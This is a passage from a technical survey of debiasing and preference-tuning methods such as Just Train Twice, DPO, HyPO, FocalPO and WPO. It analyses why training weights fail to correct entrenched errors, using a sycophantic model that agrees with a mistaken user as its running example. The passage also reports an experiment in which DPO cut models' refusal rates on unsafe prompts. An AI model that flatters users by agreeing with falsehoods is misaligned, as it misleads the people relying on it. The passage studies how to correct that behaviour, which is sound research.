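Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, got better results with a simpler procedure. They train a network in the ordinary way, stop early and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a new network on data in which each listed example appears many times. They compared this with Learning from Failure and with group DRO, a method that minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group but needs a group label on every training example. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent:

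| Task (misleading cue) | Plain training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Blond hair or not (gender) | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (negation words) | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| Toxic comment or not (mention of a demographic group) | 57.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

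In the bird task, waterbirds photographed on land made up 1.2 percent of the training images but 19.1 percent of the first network's errors. The gains came with a drop in average accuracy on the hair task, from 95.6 to 88.0 percent. Results also depended on which network supplied the list of errors. When Liu and colleagues refreshed the list every ten passes, using the network then in training, accuracy on the worst group of birds was 77.1 percent, compared with 88.6 percent when they refreshed it only every 50 passes. They don't know why a fixed list works better.

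*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) applied the idea to BERT, a small pretrained language model. Models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another often rely on shared words, and so wrongly infer from "the cat caught a mouse" that the mouse caught the cat. Utama and colleagues first fine-tuned a copy of BERT on 2,000 of the 392,000 training pairs, few enough that it learned mostly surface patterns. They then trained the main model with each example weighted by 1 − p, where p is the first model's probability for the correct label. Accuracy on sentence pairs designed to defeat the shortcut rose from 61.5 to 68.6 percent, while accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 84.5 to 81.4 percent. On a paraphrase task, the F1 score for recognising non-paraphrases that share most of their words rose from 17.6 to 69.9.

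To recover some of the lost accuracy, Utama and colleagues gradually made the weights more equal during training. A small change helped, but when the weights became fully equal by the end, the model went back to relying on the shortcut. This is relevant to the defence of self-paced learning that every example is eventually included. The weighting at the end of training affected the model more than the weighting at the start here, which suggests that a last stage of ordinary training could undo shielding as well as debiasing.

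### When the weights pick out the wrong examples

These methods assume that the examples a biased network gets wrong are mostly correctly labelled exceptions to the bias. In Ahn and Yun's coloured digits with 10 percent label noise, about 540 of the 54,000 training images conflicted with the colour bias, while nearly 5,000 had wrong labels. The biased network fails on both kinds, so most of the extra weight went to mislabelled images. Learning from Failure scored 29.9 percent, below the 39.2 percent of plain training. Just Train Twice scored 63.2 percent, but it did worse than plain training on the distorted photographs. Cleaning the labels first did not solve the problem, because the cleaning methods also removed the conflicting images.

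Ahn and Yun instead chose examples by the entropy of a biased network's prediction, which doesn't depend on the label. The network still confidently predicts the digit that goes with the colour when a matching image has the wrong label, but it is less confident on a conflicting image. Sampling uncertain images more often and then training with generalized cross-entropy raised accuracy on the digits to 91.8 percent, though the gain was less than a point on the distorted photographs with the same amounts of bias and noise. Generalized cross-entropy had scored 19.5 percent by itself, but it worked well once the exceptions were common enough. This fix would probably miss a firmly sycophantic model's worst errors, because the model's entropy is low on the prompts that produce them.

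The methods also assume that the network learns the shortcut first, which holds for some real data. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* describes a 2022 experiment in which a network quickly learned which source an X-ray came from, though it was meant to detect pneumonia. But Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built artificial tasks in which the network learned the shortcut and the real rule at the same time. On these tasks, the examples that Just Train Twice picked out overlapped poorly with the true exceptions, and giving the selected examples extra weight didn't improve accuracy on the worst group.

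Not every example contains a misleading cue. Every image in the digit benchmark has a colour linked to some digit, but *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a predictive cue in only 8 and 15 percent of the examples in two real datasets, even with a low threshold for what counts as predictive. The first network learns the real task from the examples without a cue. Because it fits them well, they get low weights, and the second network gets less useful training. On digits whose colours were unrelated to their labels, Learning from Failure scored 70.2 percent and plain training scored 94.1. Scrambling the shapes in the first network's images, so that it could learn little except colour, raised Learning from Failure's score to 93.2 percent.

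Someone still has to know what the shortcut is. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent on birds and from 81.1 to 40.6 percent on hair colour. A small number of group labels can be enough, though, as 119 labelled validation images were on birds.

Later methods use such labels more directly. Last-layer retraining, for example, takes a biased network and refits only its final layer on group-balanced data. Qiu and colleagues explain its success by showing that largely separate sets of neurons handle the shortcut and the real rule, so refitting can reduce the influence of the shortcut neurons without having to create new ones for the real rule. Nguyen (2022) reports in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that a related method, which trains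 the features and the final classifier on different parts of the data, compares well with both Just Train Twice and group DRO.

### How far agreeing with a user resembles a colour cue

Like colour, a user's stated opinion is something a model can follow without knowing anything about the subject. If users are usually right in the training conversations, the conflicting examples are the few conversations in which they are wrong. Generalized cross-entropy would give those conversations little weight, and developers do fine-tune language models with losses from the same family.

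Many prompts contain no user opinion, and a language model can learn the facts from those. A user's opinion is also evidence, since people are often right about things they know, whereas colour didn't help identify digits in the unbiased tests. A developer wants the model to give the opinion the weight it deserves, which is harder to specify than ignoring a colour. The language model's task is easier in one respect, because the digit network had to learn shapes largely from 600 exceptions, while a language model that agrees with a user that Sydney is Australia's capital may already have learned that it is Canberra and only has to give that answer.

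The digit experiments differ from alignment training most in their starting point. In the digit experiments, the shortcut formed during the training under study, and the corrected network was a new one that had never relied on it. A sycophantic model may already assign the correction a probability of only 0.001 when fine-tuning begins, so at q = 0.7 the factor p^q is 0.008 from the first step. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice would train a replacement for such a model, perhaps from a checkpoint that predates the sycophancy. Last-layer retraining starts from a network that is already biased, but it fits the final layer to balanced data with an ordinary log-likelihood loss and does not use the network's confidence for weighting.

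## Direct Preference Optimization and errors inherited from the reference model

The digit networks in the last section started from random parameters, but preference tuning starts from a model that already has learned behaviours. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) measures progress relative to that reference model. If the reference model is sycophantic, any move away from sycophancy counts as progress, even while the policy is still more likely to agree with a mistaken user than to correct them. DPO lowers the weight on a preference pair as this progress increases, so the weight can become small before the policy favours the right answer.

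### Where the weight comes from

The classical form of preference tuning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus beta times its KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer y by a factor that grows with its reward r(y):

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

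Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. DPO also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)). Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the subtraction. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))]

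Differentiating the loss shows that each step raises log π(w) − log π(l) with strength β · σ(−m), where m is the reward margin. Since β is constant, the strength varies between pairs only through σ(−m).

The margin also equals β(d + c), where d = log(π(w)/π(l)) is the policy's current preference for the right answer and c = log(π_ref(l)/π_ref(w)) is the reference log-ratio. The reference log-ratio is positive when the reference model gives the wrong answer a higher probability. At the first step d = −c, so the margin is zero and every pair has the weight of 0.5 noted in the first section, however wrong the reference model is.

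*P²-DPO* (2026), on image-related hallucinations, argues that DPO cannot teach answers the reference model would never give, because the gradient on such pairs vanishes. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also say the gradient is small when the reference model is badly wrong. Neither claim about the gradient can hold at the first step, when the weight on each pair is 0.5. A softmax also never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so "never" can only mean "very rarely". The weight does shrink later, and it shrinks more on pairs where the policy must change more.

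### The weight at the point where the order flips

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) count a pair as correctly ranked if the policy gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, they prove that this happens if and only if the loss on the pair is at most −log σ(βc). This follows because the order flips when d reaches zero, the margin at that point is βc, and the loss always falls as the margin rises.

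The table applies this to the Sydney example and to a pair with a much larger log-ratio, with beta at 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693 in every row. The last column uses the same rough calculation as earlier sections and omits the constant factor beta, which a higher learning rate can offset.

| Pair | c | Loss needed to flip | Weight at the flip | Steps to the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction at 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 230 |
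| Correction at 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 520 |
| Correction at 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 840 |
| Much larger log-ratio | 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 76,000 |

DPO therefore becomes self-shielding during training, though it is not at the first step, because the weight at the point of even odds is lower for a more entrenched error. The effect is mild for the Sydney model, where even at a probability of 0.001 the correction still has two-thirds of its starting weight when the order flips. The effect is severe at c = 50, where the pair takes about 90 times as long to reach even odds as the pair with c = 6.9, despite having only about seven times as far to go. How much DPO protects an entrenched error depends largely on whether real log-ratios are closer to 5 or to 50.

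A larger beta strengthens the effect. For the Sydney correction that starts at 0.01, a beta of 1 would reduce the weight to 0.01 at the flip.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues tested how often pairs flip in practice. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers chose between two model responses, using three random seeds for each model. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. They followed 1,000 training pairs, sorted by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly.

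In the Pythia run described in detail, the policy had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ordered pairs when the loss on held-out data was lowest. The training loss had been falling mostly because the margin grew on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later in training, when the model was overfitting. In all three kinds of model, the pairs that the best checkpoint ranked correctly tended to be those the reference model had ranked correctly.

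Published models show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues tested Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, on a set of answer pairs with several human ratings per pair. It ranked 41.5 percent of the pairs correctly before DPO and 42.1 percent afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers also didn't help much, because it gives the model no information about which of two answers is worse.

The shrinking weight is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues list three of the hardest pairs, with log-ratios of 419 to 458, whose losses at the best checkpoint were 0.95, 2.2 and 3.05. All three losses are above the starting value of 0.693, so the policy had moved the wrong way on these pairs and their weights had risen to roughly 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. DPO was already weighting these pairs heavily, but updates from other pairs outweighed theirs, so a rule that kept the weight high would have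 changed little for pairs like these.

Two papers from 2026 test the weight more directly by changing it. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the term "premature satisfaction" for when a pair loses weight while still in the wrong order. In their example, with beta at 1, the reference model favours the wrong answer by 3 nats (units of natural logarithm) and the policy still favours it by 1, but the weight is already down to 0.12. Their fix, HyPO, treats a reference model that favours the wrong answer as neutral by setting c to zero whenever it is positive. With this change, a pair with c = 50 and beta at 0.1 starts with a weight of 0.993 and still has a weight of 0.5 when the policy starts to favour the right answer.

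After training on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs, the same Llama 3 8B checkpoint ranked 55.9 percent of evaluation pairs correctly with DPO and 60.4 percent with HyPO. The average margin on the pairs that the reference model had wrong also rose faster and further with HyPO. The gain shows that the lost weight matters, but HyPO still left about 40 percent of pairs in the wrong order. A better reference model wasn't enough by itself, since even one that had already been through another kind of preference tuning favoured the rejected answer in about 45 percent of the training pairs.

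Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the reference model by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 percent of a preference dataset. They then ran DPO on the rest of the data, using the degraded model as both starting point and reference. The degraded models ranked 53 to 60 percent of pairs wrongly. During training, the policy improved on the reference but still favoured the rejected answer for a growing share of pairs. Under DPO, many of these pairs stopped just short of the point where the policy would favour the chosen answer. A loss with an added margin keeps the weight on pairs high near that point, and it moved most of them past it.

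The added margin also improved the damaged models' responses. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of a baseline model, their length-adjusted win rates were 15 to 17 percent with DPO and 24 to 28 percent with the margin. This experiment comes closest to a case of an entrenched bad disposition, although the habit was generally poor answers and the models had learned it in a single pass of fine-tuning. It doesn't show how much of DPO's poor result came from the damage, because there is no score from the same judge for an undamaged model trained with DPO.

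FocalPO, covered in the next section, takes the opposite approach to the flip result, concentrating on pairs that are already ranked correctly. This can be reasonable because when the reference model's ranking contradicts a label, the label is sometimes wrong. Yuan and colleagues concede that HyPO may amplify label noise for this reason.

### What perfect training would leave in place

Slow progress would matter less if DPO were heading for the right answer. A second theorem by Chen and colleagues describes the policy that perfect optimization would reach. If a share a of raters prefers answer w to answer l, then

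π*(w)/π*(l) = π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) · (a/(1 − a))^(1/β)

The final odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on how strongly raters agree. Suppose the reference model favours a sycophantic answer by 99 to 1, and 60 percent of raters prefer the honest one. With beta at 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, in favour of the honest answer. This reduces the odds for the sycophantic answer to 99/58, or about 1.7 to 1. Even a perfectly trained policy would therefore give the sycophantic answer more often than the honest one that most raters preferred.

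After training, the honest answer is the more likely one only if a is greater than σ(βc). If the reference model favors the other answer by 99 to 1, 61.3 percent of raters must prefer the honest one, and at 999 to 1, 66.6 percent must. When c is 50, the requirement rises to 99.3 percent. Classical preference tuning with a reward model has the same optimum, so this result comes from the tie to the reference model and isn't a defect of DPO. The tie makes training treat the reference model's habits as evidence, and the preferences of nearly evenly split raters are too weak to outweigh a strong habit.

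In most datasets, each pair has only one verdict. If a pair is considered alone, that verdict counts as unanimous, so the optimal policy gives the preferred answer infinite odds regardless of c. But the policy uses the same parameters for all pairs, so if raters choose the honest answer in 60 percent of similar conversations, it will probably learn something close to the 60 percent case.

It is hard to say how often this limit applies in practice. On pairs with four human ratings each, Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfectly trained Zephyr would rank 99 percent correctly at the median value of beta they tried, far above its actual 42 percent. Yang and colleagues, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and a beta of 0.1, calculated that the optimum itself would rank 45.5 percent of pairs wrongly. The two estimates differ mainly in how strong they take preferences to be. Chen and colleagues treat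 four agreeing raters as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which would shift a pair by 69 nats at a beta of 0.1. Yang and colleagues use scores from a reward model, which shift the average pair by only 0.2 nats, as if just 50.5 percent of raters preferred one answer. This small shift probably reflects the scale of the reward scores more than people's preferences. If so, the 45.5 percent is close to the share of pairs that the reference model already ranks wrongly.

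### Where the probability goes

DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two, so it doesn't constrain which other answers gain the probability that the rejected one loses.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied this in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* through the squeezing effect, which the first section mentioned. When training pushes one answer down, the softmax formula raises every other answer's logit in proportion to its own current probability. For example, if a model gives smooth flattery a probability of 0.90, a correction 0.09 and clumsy flattery 0.01, pushing down the clumsy flattery with a step of size 1 raises the logit of the smooth flattery by 0.90 and that of the correction by 0.09. The probabilities become 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The correction has lost about half its probability,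 although it appeared in no training example. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely and the model was already confident in a different answer. Both conditions hold when a firmly sycophantic model trains on someone else's examples of flattery.

In a DPO pair, the push on the preferred answer can offset the effect that the push on the rejected answer has on other logits. If both answers are single tokens, the two pushes cancel exactly on every other logit. In longer answers they don't, because the model has a different context for each answer after the first token that differs.

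To study this effect in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained six models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many other responses to the same prompts. During DPO, the preferred answer, the rejected answer and rephrasings of both became less likely, while the tokens that already had the highest probability became more likely. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a larger gain than the preferred answers had made in supervised fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland observe that this reinforces whatever bias the model started with.

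Their remedy is to fine-tune on both answers before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer improbable when DPO starts lowering its probability. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the resulting model's responses to the ordinary pipeline's 69 percent of the time, and Claude did so 60 percent of the time. For sycophancy, this would mean first training the model to flatter, which few developers would want. Using the model's own flattery as the rejected answer should have much the same effect.

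Later papers have found the effect in other settings. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) analyses it in models that take images as well as text, and traces it to rejected answers that are obviously bad. DPO already gives such pairs a low weight, but often not low enough to stop the push on the rejected answer from doing damage. A weight that falls faster would help here, whereas a pair in the wrong order needs the opposite. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* notes that reinforcement learning and methods for making models forget data also push answers down. But *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that pushing answers down may be part of the reason DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

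The preferred answer can lose probability while the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it by training models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

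The squeezing effect can't explain this, because the two pushes cancel for single tokens. Razin and colleagues trace it to how a network computes logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit measures how well that vector matches the network's internal state. Training on the pair moves the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". That difference leaves out much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, so the words that gain probability may have nothing to do with "No".

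In a second experiment, on safety, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model for each unsafe prompt. They labelled refusal as better than compliance, and used a reward model to choose when both responses refused or both complied. In more than 70 percent of pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, even though the labels favoured refusal in every pair where only one response refused. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs whose responses had the most distinct internal representations prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred response also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

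These models mostly behaved well at the start, so the result doesn't show training failing to correct an entrenched habit. Razin and colleagues also stress that displacement is distinct from the failure to flip a pair's ranking, since a pair can end in the right order while both its answers become rare. The choice of pairs therefore matters for sycophancy, because a dataset that mostly compares polite corrections with blunt ones, or mild flattery with gross flattery, could move the model toward behavior that no one labeled as preferred.

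### Rankings, behaviour and length

Ranking single answers can make a model look more sycophantic than it is. The flip experiment measures the order of two particular answers, neither of which a user sees. Suppose a model can phrase a correction in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.0006, and an agreement in ten ways, each with a probability of 0.04. Every pair of a correction and an agreement is then in the wrong order, with c at 4.2, but the model still corrects the user 60 percent of the time.

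Models also improve without many flips. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, only 55.9 percent of pairs ended in the right order, yet judges preferred DPO's responses to those of its starting checkpoint. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to the reference model's, rose together early in training. Later, as the parameters moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

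Chen and colleagues then varied the reference model's influence by multiplying c in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. At 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at 0 the reference term is gone and the weight at the flip is 0.5 for every pair. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the factor was 1.25 or more, but diverged when a weaker reference term let the model move further from the reference model. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margin too far damages abilities acquired in pretraining, so removing the reference term to correct a habit could also damage those abilities. HyPO, which neutralizes the term only where it favours the rejected answer, raised both win rates and ranking accuracy, so a selective change may avoid much of that damage.

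A more serious problem for the flip result is that c depends heavily on length, because each extra token makes an answer less likely. The largest log-ratio that Chen and colleagues list, 458 nats, comes from a pair in which the preferred answer is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The model ranks the second answer higher because it is short, not because of anything to do with VPNs. Across HH-RLHF, most models in the study ranked about 46 percent of pairs correctly, and slightly more than half when the scores were averaged per token. Length probably also contributes a good deal to the typical spread of 47 nats that Yang and colleagues found in their reference model's preferences.

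A correction and an agreement of similar length differ mainly in their first few words, so the log-ratio should be close to the strength of the model's habit of agreeing, perhaps 5 or 7 nats. At those values, DPO's weight on the pair stays above 0.3 until the correction becomes more likely than the agreement. Corrections written by people or by another model would have larger log-ratios, because their phrasing is improbable under the policy at many points unrelated to the disagreement. DPO's weight on the pair would then fall because of style, and much of its early progress could be in learning that style.

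### Fresh pairs and refreshed references

Both problems are smaller if the policy generates the answers. Its corrections contain no phrasing from another source to inflate c, and its sycophantic answers are probable enough that training can make them less likely without much squeezing. Chen and colleagues recommend methods of this kind but didn't test them. The refusal experiment shows that using such pairs isn't enough to make training safe, since every answer in it came from the model being trained. Such pairs are also hard to collect when the model's habit is strong. If a model corrects the user once in a thousand answers, sampling two answers per prompt produces a correction for about one prompt in 500. The other pairs compare two sycophantic answers.

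Periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy resets the margin to zero and the weight to 0.5. For the pair with c = 50, if the reference is replaced each time the policy has moved 10 nats, the weight never falls below 0.27, and by the same rough calculation the order flips after about 6,800 steps instead of 76,000. Replacement also changes the optimum. In the example where 60 percent of raters favor honesty, one round of perfect training leaves odds of 1.7 to 1 for sycophancy, and a second round starting from there ends at about 34 to 1 for honesty.

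The same compounding works against the developer if most raters prefer flattery. If 60 percent do, each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 58. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that a policy distorted by noisy preferences carries its bias into the next round when it becomes the reference model, and that later rounds may amplify the error. Keeping the reference model fixed slows the correction of a habit, but it also limits how much bad labels can strengthen one.

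## Preference methods that weight answer pairs by the model's own likelihoods

The falling weight in DPO is a side effect of its formula, but several later methods deliberately reweight preference pairs using the policy's own probabilities. FocalPO gives less weight to pairs on which the policy's rewards contradict the label, and Weighted Preference Optimization gives less to pairs that the policy would be unlikely to generate. Both raise scores on chat benchmarks, but so does ConfPO, which trains only on the tokens to which the policy assigns lower probability.

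### FocalPO: less weight where the rewards contradict the label

DPO rarely flips the model's ranking of a pair, which can support opposite conclusions. HyPO restores the lost weight on pairs the reference model ranks wrongly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *FocalPO* that training should instead put less weight on pairs that are hard for the policy to rank. They reverse focal loss, an image-recognition loss that emphasizes hard examples, so that it favours easy ones.

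For FocalPO, let p stand for σ(m), the chance of the preferred answer winning that the policy's reward margin m implies, instead of the target probability. DPO's loss is −ln p. FocalPO's loss is −p^g ln p, where g sets how strongly the method discounts hard pairs. Since p changes with m at the rate p(1 − p), differentiating the loss gives this weight:

p^g · (1 − p) · (1 + g ln p)

With g = 0 this is DPO's weight, 1 − p. Liu and colleagues set g to 0.05. They also tried the loss −(1 − p) ln p, which emphasizes hard pairs. Its weight appears in the last column.

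| p | Reward margin | DPO | FocalPO | Version emphasizing hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.03 |

The suppression is mild. A pair at p = 0.1 still gets about seven times the weight of a pair at 0.9, compared with nine times under DPO. FocalPO's weight is highest at a margin of about −2.2, so pairs that the model ranks moderately wrong still get the most weight. A large g would be much riskier because at g = 1 the weight turns negative once p falls below 0.37, and training would then push those pairs further in the wrong direction.

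FocalPO counts a pair as wrong when its reward margin is negative, meaning the policy has moved toward the rejected answer since training began. In their flip experiment, Chen and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the two answers. Every margin is zero at the first step, so FocalPO gives every pair the same initial weight of 0.47, even those the reference model ranks badly. If the Sydney correction starts at a probability of 0.001 and improves steadily, with beta at 0.1, its weight when the order of the two answers flips is 0.32 under FocalPO and 0.33 under DPO.

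FocalPO mainly affects a correction when updates from other pairs push the model away from the preferred answer. This had happened with the three hardest pairs that Chen and colleagues list, and FocalPO would have cut their weights from 0.61, 0.89 and 0.95 to 0.56, 0.71 and 0.69. The same could happen to corrections in a dataset where most labels reward agreement, though a reduction of this size would seldom determine whether the model learns them.

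Liu and colleagues tested FocalPO on two models using AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.2 percent with DPO to 54.7 percent with FocalPO. The raw win rate rose less, from 47.5 to 49.8 percent. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-controlled rate rose from 20.6 to 22.5 percent.

The version emphasizing hard pairs did worse than DPO, which Liu and colleagues take as support for favouring easy pairs. But that version changes DPO's weights far more than FocalPO does. The weight at p = 0.1 is nine times the weight at p = 0.9 in DPO, seven times in FocalPO, and 52 times in the version emphasizing hard pairs. The comparison therefore shows that strongly emphasizing hard pairs hurt win rates in this setting, but it doesn't test the effect of emphasizing them mildly or discounting them strongly.

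An appendix to *FocalPO* reports results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The Llama model scored 51.7 before preference tuning, 56.3 after DPO and 59.7 after FocalPO. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, scored higher, at 63.9. FocalPO also beat DPO on the Mistral model, by 55.0 to 53.1. These results show no sign that the discount preserves falsehoods. However, the appendix does not test sycophancy, and a model that answers a question correctly when asked neutrally can still agree with a user who states the wrong answer.

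### Weighted Preference Optimization

Developers often train on pairs that other models wrote because they are cheap and plentiful, but these pairs may be very different from the policy's own output. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Weighted Preference Optimization, which multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the policy's likelihoods of both answers to approximate training on the policy's own answers. Each likelihood is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so long answers don't automatically get tiny weights.

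If the Sydney answers are single tokens, WPO's extra factor is the probability of the correction times the probability of agreement, which is 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.000999 for the three versions of the model. These are the same numbers as the push under the loss 1 − p, so in this case WPO, unlike DPO, is self-shielding from the first step. By the same rough calculation as before, the most sycophantic version needs about 107,000 steps to reach even odds, compared with 840 under DPO.

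Longer answers change the result a great deal, because the geometric mean spreads one improbable word over the whole answer. The table shows the extra factor relative to the mildest case, assuming that both answers have the same length and differ in probability only at the first word:

| Probability of the correction's first word | One token | Five tokens | Fifty tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
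| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

Short corrections lose weight because of the model's tendency to agree, but in a fifty-token answer, a much stronger tendency reduces the weight by only 9 percent. Long corrections lose weight mostly because someone else wrote them. If a person wrote the correction and its tokens have a typical probability of 0.2, while the policy's own phrasing would average 0.6, the factor falls to a third of what it would otherwise be, regardless of which answer about Sydney the model favors.

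Zhou and colleagues noticed that raw likelihoods also give too little weight to open-ended prompts, because when many continuations are good, even the policy's own answers have low token probabilities. Their calibrated version divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens there. A simpler variant divides by the probability of the most likely token.

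Calibration leaves the weight on the Sydney correction almost unchanged. If a thousand tokens are equally likely, each has a raw probability of 0.001 and the sum of the squared probabilities is also 0.001, so dividing the first by the second gives a calibrated value of 1. In the most sycophantic Sydney model, the correction has the same raw probability, but the sum of squares is 0.998, so the calibrated value stays at about 0.001. Calibration therefore restores the weight where the policy is uncertain but leaves it very low where the policy is confident of something else, as it is when a disposition is entrenched.

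*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) questions whether likelihood is the right weight. If the starting model generated the answers, the proper correction is the current policy's probability divided by the starting model's. WPO's weight agrees with this ratio only if the starting model assigns all answers equal probability. At the first training step, the ratio is 1 for every answer, even improbable ones. A starting model that rarely corrects users also produces few corrections for the data, and WPO reduces their influence further by giving them low weight.

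When another model wrote the answers, the low weight is closer to what WPO is designed to produce. WPO weights answer pairs to imitate training on the policy's own answers. A firmly sycophantic policy would almost never write the correction itself, so WPO gives the correction almost no weight. It can therefore reproduce the main weakness of training on the policy's own answers, even when the developer has a good correction ready.

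WPO improves chat performance. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) report length-controlled win rates of 24.4 percent for WPO and 15.1 percent for DPO on a Mistral 7B model, and 23.1 percent for WPO and 18.2 percent for DPO on Llama 3 8B. On TruthfulQA, however, WPO scored slightly below DPO in all four settings that Zhou and colleagues compared, and in the tests by Gao and colleagues it scored lower on two models and higher on two.

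The preferred answer's likelihood may not be necessary. When Zhou and colleagues weighted by one answer at a time, the rejected answer's likelihood produced most of the gain, while the preferred answer's likelihood mostly did worse than DPO. This fits the squeezing effect, since a low weight on improbable rejected answers limits the damage from pushing them down. Weighting by the rejected answer alone would also remove the shielding in the Sydney example. The rejected answer in that example is the model's own agreement, so the weights would be 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, slightly higher for the more entrenched versions.

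In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech generator to prefer human recordings to its own output. With beta at 0.1, the share of words that a speech recognizer got wrong rose from 3.87 percent before training to 4.59 percent with DPO and 4.81 percent with WPO. Both methods made every recording in a fixed test set less likely. Two methods that score the preferred and rejected answers separately made nearly all of the recordings more likely and kept the error rate slightly below its starting value. Speech generation is a very different problem from sycophancy, but WPO showed no clear advantage here with preferred answers from outside the model, the kind of data it was designed for.

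### Choosing the less likely tokens within an answer

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's confidence in the opposite direction, applying the preference loss only to tokens whose probability is at or below the average for their answer. Yoon and colleagues reasoned that predictable tokens carry little information about why one answer is better, and found that the less likely tokens also produce larger gradients.

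In the correction about Sydney, the rule keeps "Actually", which has a probability of 0.001, and probably drops "Canberra". It also drops the first word of the agreement, since a sycophantic model gives that word a probability near 1. Dropping it removes almost none of the training signal. Where the two answers diverge, raising the correction's first word supplies 99.9 percent of the combined push on the two logits, because the softmax lowers the competing word at the same time. The rule drops the correction's first word only when its probability rises above the answer's average, and by then the correction may already be the likelier reply.

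Yoon and colleagues built the method on SimPO, which compares the average log-probabilities of the two answers and trains the preferred one to lead by a set amount. Because SimPO has no reference model to measure progress from, a pair's weight depends only on how the policy currently ranks the two answers. With a scale factor of 2 and a target lead of 1.6, for example, any pair whose two averages are equal has a weight of 0.83, wherever it started. An entrenched pair therefore keeps most of its weight until the policy changes its ranking.

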